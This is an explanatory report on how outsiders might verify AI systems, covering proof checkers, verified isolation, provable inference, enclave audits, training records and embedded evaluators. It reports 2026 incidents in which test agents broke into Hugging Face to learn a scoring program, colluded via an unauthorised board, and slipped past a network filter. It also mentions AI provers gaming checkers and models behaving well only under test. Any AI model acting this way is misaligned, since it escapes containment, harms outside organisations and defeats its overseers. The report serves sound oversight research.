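If two checkers each missed one invalid proof in 10,000, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million. This calculation doesn't apply if the prover searches for invalid proofs that both checkers will accept, as a dishonest developer or an AI system rewarded for passing the check might do. A second checker still helps, because the prover then needs a proof that exploits a flaw in each. It helps most when auditors use current versions of both checkers and the two share as little code as possible.

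In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean would come with four additional checkers and a single command to run them all. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under close human supervision. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so rechecking a large proof need not take long.

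Con-leche's proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime it depends on. Its supervisor therefore used AI to translate Con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A flaw in one compiler is unlikely to appear in the other.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a user. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows that a bug in a function that extracts pieces of text makes Lean display tick marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. An outsider should therefore export the certificate and run a separate checker on it, rather than rely on a screenshot or the developer's own installation of Lean. Lean's new command does the export and the check automatically.

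### The machinery around a model

According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a report in June 2026 on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. The answer depends on the component, because some have short rules and little code, while others have millions of lines of code.

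*Isolation of test environments.* A developer who tests a model's hacking skills wants to be sure that the model can't reach real systems. A proof would have to show that data can leave the test machine only through listed connections. seL4 is the closest existing result, but AI developers mostly use Linux, which has thousands of times as much code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a bug in the part of Linux that decides whether small added programs are safe to run inside its kernel. That component does a job similar to the one Necula and Lee proposed in 1996, but it has not itself been proved correct.

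Engineers could put an unverified Linux system inside a verified boundary, as in the helicopter. But the graphics processors that run models can read and write memory directly, so the proof would also have to cover the hardware that restricts that access.

*Protection of weights.* A server could run a version of the household's spending program that counts bytes instead of dollars. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the verified program lets at most one gigabyte a day leave the server, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 1,000 days to copy them. The program is short and as easy to prove correct as before. But the limit has to be high enough for the model's normal replies, and it doesn't stop a thief who copies from many servers at once or an employee who removes a disk.

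*Logging.* An auditor wants to know that the log is complete and unedited. This requires that no action takes effect until it is logged, and that no program can change an earlier entry. This is another short rule for a small component, and proving it doesn't require a description of the model. The proof covers only the record itself, so someone still has to read it and recognise a harmful action.

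*Compilers and inference code.* Inference code computes a model's output from its weights. A specification is available because a few lines can define how to multiply two tables of numbers, though the optimised version may run to thousands of lines. CompCert shows that people can verify a compiler for ordinary processors. But inference runs on thousands of threads at once, and the Anthropic and Theorem proofs cover only a single thread. Optimised code also adds numbers in a different order, so the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues described applies here too.

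Chip designers already use formal verification. Axiomise (2025) says that it has verified more than a dozen processors in six years and found rare faults in a new RISC-V design within weeks. This account comes from a company that sells verification tools, and it covers only processor cores, which are one part of a machine for running AI. A proof about a chip's design also doesn't show that the factory followed the design.

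Help Net Security reports another flaw, this one in Caliptra, a component meant to ensure that a chip starts only approved software. The flaw could have let unverified software run. This matters for the outsider's fourth question because attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running, depends on such components.

Anthropic found these flaws with AI code review, without formal proofs. In a related experiment, its researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of old versions of several programs, which contained 21 known bugs. When the model had to work out for itself what the code was meant to do, it found eight of the bugs by attempting an informal proof of correctness. It found all 21 when the researchers told it which rule the code should obey. A developer can therefore gain a lot by writing down exact rules for a component, even before anyone proves that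 the component follows them.

Logging and limits on outgoing data are the easiest places to start. A verified boundary around the test environment would be more useful, but it would take more work and depend on hardware that current proofs mostly leave out.

### Would proofs have stopped the escapes of 2026?

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how much a verified boundary would help. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

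The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

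A proof about the operating system would not have prevented a misconfiguration. If someone mistakenly gives a test machine access to the internet, even a perfectly verified kernel will enforce that permission. A separate proof about the configuration might have helped. Suppose a test machine can reach a file server, which can reach the internet to fetch updates. Each connection looks reasonable, but together they may form a route from the test machine to the internet. A program can follow every chain of connections and either find such a route or prove that none exists, as long as its list of connections is complete.

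The unauthorised board is closer to what existing theorems cover. If the rule is that no agent may pass information to another, a proof about information flow can rule out every shared place where one agent writes and another reads. 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, which is too many for a person to check but not for a machine. The proof would have to cover every service the agents could use, because it would not rule out a board on an unlisted server.

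A proof could have stopped the September agent only if the filter failed because its code broke its own rule, an error that verification would have exposed. If the code followed the rule but the rule itself allowed a way out, the filter would have passed verification and the agent would still have got out.

METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. A verified and correctly configured boundary could have kept them away from the company's systems, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do. A boundary also cannot stop harm that passes through a connection the developer has deliberately opened. An agent with permission to email customers can send them a fraudulent invoice even if everything proved about the operating system, the log and the chip holds.

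## How can an outsider know that the evidence concerns the model in use?

A developer could give an auditor a carefully trained model that passes every safety test, then serve the public a cheaper one. It could also serve the tested model for a day and retrain it overnight. In both cases the auditor's report would accurately describe a model that nobody is using. The outsider's fourth question is therefore whether what was proved applies to the model in use. Publishing the weights would largely answer it, but most frontier developers keep them secret.

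*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without users noticing. It could send requests to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights with fewer digits (quantization), skip layers, drop the earlier part of a conversation, cut the model's hidden reasoning short, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. Any of these might change how the model handles a dangerous request, even if the provider only wanted to cut costs.

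Users can't reliably detect changes to a model from its replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests on text alone are poor at detecting quantization. An auditor can detect it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, but only with a copy of the correct model for comparison. The paper concluded that no software method then available would let users reliably catch a provider determined to evade them.

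### A fingerprint of the weights

A developer can start by publishing a cryptographic hash of its model's weights before an audit. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string, often 64 characters long, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. The developer therefore can't later swap in other weights and claim that it meant those. Cryptographers call the published string a commitment. Nobody can work out the weights from it, but anyone who already has a copy of the weights can confirm that they match. To prevent this, the developer can mix a secret random number into the file before hashing it.

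Developers can also commit to the weights in blocks, using a Merkle tree. They hash each block, then hash the results in pairs until a single string remains. A 200-gigabyte model has 200 million one-kilobyte blocks. To prove that a block belongs to the model, the developer reveals the block and 28 hashes, which together take less than two kilobytes.

The commitment has to cover the file that the servers run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that a signature on the original weights doesn't cover the quantized version that people often use. An auditor can't reliably check that version by repeating the quantization and comparing the files. In a pilot with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, conversions of the same weights done without tampering gave three different files, and the published file matched none of them. One compiler setting removed the differences on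 the platforms tested, with a negligible loss of quality. The paper recommends making this setting the default and having whoever quantizes a model sign a record of the exact inputs and settings.

A commitment identifies a model, but it doesn't show that this model produced any particular answer. An outsider needs further evidence for that.

### Checking a product without repeating it

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. An outsider could check the multiplications by repeating them, but this would take as much hardware as the developer used. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking a product takes far less work than computing it.

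Suppose the developer claims that *AB* = *C*, where all three are tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. The checker makes a column *r* of *n* random entries, each 0 or 1, then multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If the claim is true, the two always agree. Multiplying a table by a column takes *n*² multiplications, so the test takes 3*n*², while recomputing *AB* by the standard method takes *n*³. When *n* is 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

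For example, let the rows of *A* be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of *B* be (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of the true product are (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a dishonest developer reports 51 instead of 50.

| Random column *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
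| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The test catches any error at least half the time. If *C* is wrong, the table *AB* − *C* contains a number *d* that isn't 0, say in column *j*. Changing the *j*th entry of *r* from 0 to 1 adds *d* to the total for the row containing *d*, so at least one of the two choices gives a total that isn't 0 and exposes the error. The probability that twenty independent tests all miss the error is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million, and together they need 1/68 as many multiplications as recomputing the product.

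The developer must not know *r* before it reports *C*. If it knew that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of *C*. The checker can also draw each entry of *r* from a larger range. With two billion possible values, a single test has at most a one in two billion chance of missing an error.

However, Freivalds' test requires the checker to have *A* and *B*, and in a language model one of them usually holds the weights.

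### From one product to a whole reply

Newer proof systems let the developer keep the weights and send only a few numbers about them. Many use a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about a single value.

Suppose the developer has committed to four numbers, *f*(0, 0) = 3, *f*(0, 1) = 1, *f*(1, 0) = 4 and *f*(1, 1) = 1, and claims that they add up to 9. Straight lines between these values define *f* for other inputs, so *f*(*x*, 0) = 3 + *x* and *f*(*x*, 1) = 1.

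1. The developer adds these two and sends the result, 4 + *x*. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 5, add up to 9.
2. The checker picks a random *x*, say 10. The formula gives 14.
3. The developer sends a formula for *f*(10, *y*), which is 13 − 12*y*. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 13 and 1, add up to 14.
4. The checker picks a random *y*, say 5. The formula gives −47, and the developer must use its commitment to prove that *f*(10, 5) really is −47.

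A developer who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the false formula gives a wrong value for almost every random *x*. The developer must then send another false formula to support that value, and the check in step 4 exposes the false claim unless a random choice happens to land where the false and true lines meet. Adding a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds instead of two. The same method can check matrix products, because each entry is a sum, but it uses curves instead of lines.

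In practice the developer computes the random numbers itself instead of waiting for a checker to send them. It hashes everything it has committed to and sent so far, so it can't choose its claims to suit the numbers. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, such as rounding, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

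These systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, so a sum can wrap round, as it did in the household's spending program. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. An equation may hold for the remainders but not for the original numbers, which would let a dishonest prover change the computation and still pass. Solberg's system therefore also proves limits on every quantity, so that no calculation can wrap round.

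A zero-knowledge proof adds random masks so that the checker learns only that a statement is true, in this case that the model with a given fingerprint produces a given reply to a given prompt. The checker needs the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the proof, but not the weights.

### How fast are the proofs?

In early 2025, *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that an existing method would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to check it. Some systems were already faster on smaller models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved replies by GPT-2, and Solberg puts the time for this at about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. The company Polyhedra (2025) announced a proving time of 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights, on one processor core. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the preprint behind this figure doesn't describe the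 experiment and hasn't been peer reviewed.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for provable inference built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

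Solberg's Sable appeared the same month. The table compares both with zkLLM, the leading system of 2024. Solberg gives zkLLM's speed on a model with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives its proof size and checking time, from a run on a model with 7 billion weights.

| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second, one graphics processor | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
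|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 2.6 | 0.18 MB (7 billion weights) | 2.4 s (7 billion weights) | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 s on one core | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | 110 | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 21 s on one thread | Yes |

The three systems ran on different graphics processors, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Solberg also reports proofs of texts up to 16,384 tokens long, while FlashProve is limited to 1,024. But together, about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a model's weights, so for now Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Another company, Attestable, reports between 53 and 77 tokens a second, but Infobae notes that the company hasn't published its code.

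Proving a reply still takes much more computing than writing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving program, and FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as a standard serving program. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At FlashProve's speed, one graphics processor could prove the answers to 3,000 test questions, at 1,024 tokens each, in about eight hours. A service that produces a billion answers of that length a day would need about 108,000 graphics processors to prove them all. A developer could therefore prove its test results, but probably only a sample of its ordinary replies.

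To rely on such a proof, the outsider must trust the hash function, the mathematics of the proof system and the program that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, and wrote a slow checker in Lean that this soundness proof covers. Most people would use the fast C++ checker, which matched the Lean version on every test but has no correctness proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

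### A whole-number copy of the model

The proofs also concern a slightly different model from the one most providers run. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can change a reply from one run to the next. FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always gives the same result for the same input.

The two versions often disagree. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version picks a different next token from the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching at every position, even at the lower rate. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every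 position. An honest provider running its usual software could not prove such replies under the strict rule.

FlashProve's main benchmark avoids the problem by checking one token per request. An optional rule checks every token but accepts some that weren't the model's top-ranked token, which makes it easier for a provider to cheat. Neither rule checks whether the provider chose tokens at random in the promised way, and Solberg points out that a reply cut short would pass as a complete one.

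A provider could instead serve the whole-number version. Solberg's program for doing this generated text slightly faster than a common 8-bit format with one user at a time, but ran at 79% of that format's speed with 32 users. Whole-number versions are also somewhat less accurate, although two of the three models tested stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on school-level mathematics and general-knowledge tests. An auditor would then have to test the whole-number version, because that is the one the public would use.

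Song, an independent researcher, proposes leaving the provider's software as it is and proving only randomly chosen pieces of each computation, with an allowance for rounding. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the problem is 1/2¹⁰⁵. Song asks for so many checks because a dishonest provider could discard failed attempts and try again. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider would have about one chance in a trillion of passing all the checks.

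The system's weakness is that its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. Lowering the limit to 10% would raise the total across its three kinds of check from 315 to 2,073, and a proof would take about 6.6 times as much work. In the preprint, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, so the approach is still far from frontier scale.

### Secret tests on a secret model

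A different kind of evidence comes from a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer installed, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of the software they expected.

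*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves, so that an auditor can test a model without seeing it and the developer never sees the questions. Such an audit could go as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a test program, and both inspect its source code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement containing the program's hash.
3. Both sides check the statement. The auditor then sends the questions and the developer sends the weights, each encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
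4. The program runs the test and releases only the score, with fingerprints of the weights and of the questions.
5. The chip signs this result, and the auditor publishes it.

Keeping the test questions secret stops the developer from training the model to pass them. It is also useful when the questions are themselves dangerous, for example because they describe steps in making a weapon. The audit doesn't require a whole-number version of the model or a mathematical proof of each reply, so it avoids the 40- to 90-fold overhead of current proofs.

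A signed score still describes only the model in the test enclave. To show that the public is getting the same model, the developer would also have to run its public servers in enclaves that attest to the same fingerprint. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* judges this the most robust protection against model substitution by software. It adds that outsiders need to be able to inspect the serving software, because they can't learn what an unknown program does from its hash.

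Relying on an enclave means trusting the chip's manufacturer, including its keys, software and defences against leaks. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to such hardware can sometimes break its protection, and a developer that owns its data centre has that access. Song also objects that attestation ties a provider to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI processors.

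### Recomputing a sample

An auditor who is allowed to hold the weights, or who has access to an enclave that holds them, can rerun the model on some of the requests and compare the new replies with the originals. When they differ, it is hard to tell whether the cause is dishonesty or rounding.

In *TOPLOC*, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor runs the text through the model again, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the resulting activity with the fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

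The method in *DiFR* (2025) can check a provider's replies from their text alone. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines how a model makes its random choices. An honest provider's replies then match the auditor's almost everywhere, and frequent disagreements are evidence of cheating. The paper measures accuracy as the chance that a dishonest reply looks more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model quantized to 4 bits, this score passed 0.999 within 300 tokens. When the auditor also had fingerprints of the model's internal activity, two tokens were enough.

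*IMMACULATE* (2026) tests single requests against a threshold that an honest provider should fail at most once in 100,000 requests. A quantized model fails at least 1.3% of the time, and a substituted model more than 40% of the time. If a provider quantized every request, an auditor would need to test about 229 of them for a 95% chance of catching it. If the provider substituted the model on every request, six would be enough. The 1-in-100,000 false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only thousands of honest requests and produced no false alarms.

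Some schemes reduce what the auditor has to recompute. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the internal values of a computation and then reveals those along a single path through the network. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof. A client can check the paper's proof, which is about 3.4 MB, in about 12 milliseconds. But each check covers only one path and reveals the weights on it, so the provider would have to limit the number of checks.

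These methods suit a regulator better than a customer. Song notes that rerunning a request requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed model don't have. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a guarded facility where inspectors could rerun work without any confidential data leaving, even in encrypted form. The recomputing would run on powerful ordinary hardware and wouldn't require a chip that both sides trust. Only a few simple devices, for jobs such as hashing, would have to be secure.

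### Evidence about training

An outsider may also want to know how the developer made the model, such as whether it used forbidden data or more computing power than it declared. Inspecting the finished weights may not be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that some backdoors can't be detected that way.

In proof-of-learning, the developer records the training settings, the order of the data and copies of the weights at regular intervals. A checker can start from one saved copy, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that repeating the whole run is unworkable, because it would take as much computation as the original training and the developer would have to reveal its data.

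Checking a sample of the segments takes less compute than checking them all, but it is much more likely to catch large deceptions than small ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the checker repeats 100 at random. If the developer falsified ten, the checker has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the developer falsified only one, to plant a backdoor, the chance of finding it is 10%.

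*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two checks that make a false record harder to produce. First, the trainer commits to its random seed in advance, so it can't pick random numbers to get the weights it wants. Second, the checker tests a saved copy of the model on the examples that the record lists just before it. The copy should do unusually well on them, because a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. In experiments, these methods caught every previously published attack on proof-of-learning, though a developer could still invent a new one.

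Different graphics processors round differently, so an honest repeat of a training run may not match the original exactly. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* presents a method that solves this by computing with extra precision, rounding at fixed points in the computation and recording which way close values were rounded. With this method, training runs for two models were reproduced exactly across three types of processor. The larger model had 117 million weights.

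*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses an enclave to recompute randomly chosen pieces of a fine-tuning run, in which a provider trains an existing model further for a customer. In one experiment where the provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, this caught it 87.3% of the time. According to the paper, the checks for most kinds of cheating can't flag an honest provider, because they compare hashes that must match exactly.

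Zero-knowledge proofs of training exist too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models with between 0.125 and 13 billion weights, each covering a challenge of 512 tokens. Proving took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. At the largest model's rate, a training run of a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years to prove on the same hardware, so a developer could prove only a very small sample of it.

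### From "trust our score" to a score anyone can check

All these methods show that a certain computation took place, but not that its result is safe. If a model gives instructions for making a poison, a valid zero-knowledge proof shows only that the model with a particular fingerprint gave them.

The evidence becomes useful for safety when an auditor combines it with a test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers publish a certificate of a model's benchmark score, made up of proofs of the model's outputs. Customers then don't have to take the developer's word for the score, because the certificate ties it to a model with a particular fingerprint. They can check that the replies they receive carry the same fingerprint. If the developer changes the model, the fingerprint changes too, so everyone can see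 that the old score no longer applies.

As in Freivalds' test, the order of events matters. The developer should commit to the model before seeing the questions, because otherwise it could train the model on them. The auditor should choose the random seed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a question 10% of the time. A developer free to pick the seed would soon find one that gives a harmless answer, and the proof that the model produced that answer would be valid.

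After the test, an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of ordinary replies. The developer must send the replies before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. By the rule of three, 300 proofs would very probably expose a developer that used another model for 1% of its replies. If the developer used another model for only one reply in a million, perhaps for a single customer, the auditor would need about three million proofs.

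The fingerprint must cover more than the weights. The same weights can behave differently with another hidden system prompt (instructions the developer adds to each conversation) or without the filter that screened replies during the test. Song's commitment therefore includes hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. Even if everything is identical, a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and a proof that the tested model is the one in use can't detect this.

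## How would auditors and regulators use a proof?

A regulator has to decide whether to allow a whole product, but a proof covers only one precisely stated property. Somebody therefore has to collect the proofs, test results and records, judge how well they support a claim about safety, and report the conclusion to people who will never see the evidence. Auditors do this in finance and certification authorities do it in aviation, but the profession is only starting to form for frontier AI.

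Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model, as any customer can. The few with better access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested, what they tested and what they published. Most assessments covered one model at one moment. Developers often updated the system afterwards without letting the evaluators test it again.

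### Four levels of assurance

Each of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose adds to the access of the level below.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
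| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
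| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments began soon after January 2026. At that time Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

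An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so they may catch mistakes but would probably miss a lie. Such an audit would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

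The higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor can be right about the part they examined and wrong about the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the public chatbot may be well protected while business partners use a preview version with fewer filters. A true theorem about the public chatbot could mislead people in the same way, because it would not cover the preview.

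In the summary of the levels, formal verification appears only at AAL-4, and only for provenance tools, the software that keeps cryptographic records of how a developer made a model and where it runs. AAL-3 already requires these records. AAL-4 also requires the tools to be open source and formally verified, because a determined developer would attack the record-keeping. At all four levels, auditors judge the model's behaviour by testing it, attacking it and, at the higher levels, studying its internals, and no level requires a proof of what the model will say.

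Provenance tools are ordinary programs with fairly short rules, so it is sensible to ask for proofs about them. But an auditor could also use a proof well below AAL-4. At AAL-1, the auditor may have to accept a written assurance that a filter screens every request. If the developer supplied the serving code and a certificate, the auditor could check that claim without seeing the model's weights.

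### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company with long-term access to its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six people from METR company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of how the models are built.

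According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. So far METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Organisations in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish.

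Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company calls the comparison imperfect. A bank examiner works for the state and has legal powers, while METR relies on an agreement with the company it is examining. The access goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, which would let the auditor examine anything, including the details Anthropic withholds.

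OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the two had staff escorts and used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If OpenAI could state a fix as an exact rule, a certificate would let the evaluators check it without returning to the building.

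Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood, said the company told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any intellectual property. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

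OpenAI said all three researchers had repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it cited an internal investigation but declined to argue individual cases in public. METR declined to comment. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, an audit that depends on interviews will suffer if employees believe that talking to auditors could get them fired. The three said their former colleagues now feared this.

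On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

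Critics said this was less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

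Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how such a contract affects the evidence an auditor can publish. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

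Even an auditor with deep access may be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could still give their main conclusions about risk, and they published a table showing which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Their main finding was that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the missing details could help others speed up too.

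Zero-knowledge proofs could solve part of this problem by confirming the test scores of unreleased models. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A proof can show that a score is genuine, but readers still need an evaluator whose judgment they trust to interpret it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

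### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks. It doesn't mention formal proof. A provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard may show compliance by other adequate means. It could presumably include a proof in its evidence, but the article has no rule for how much weight a regulator should give it.

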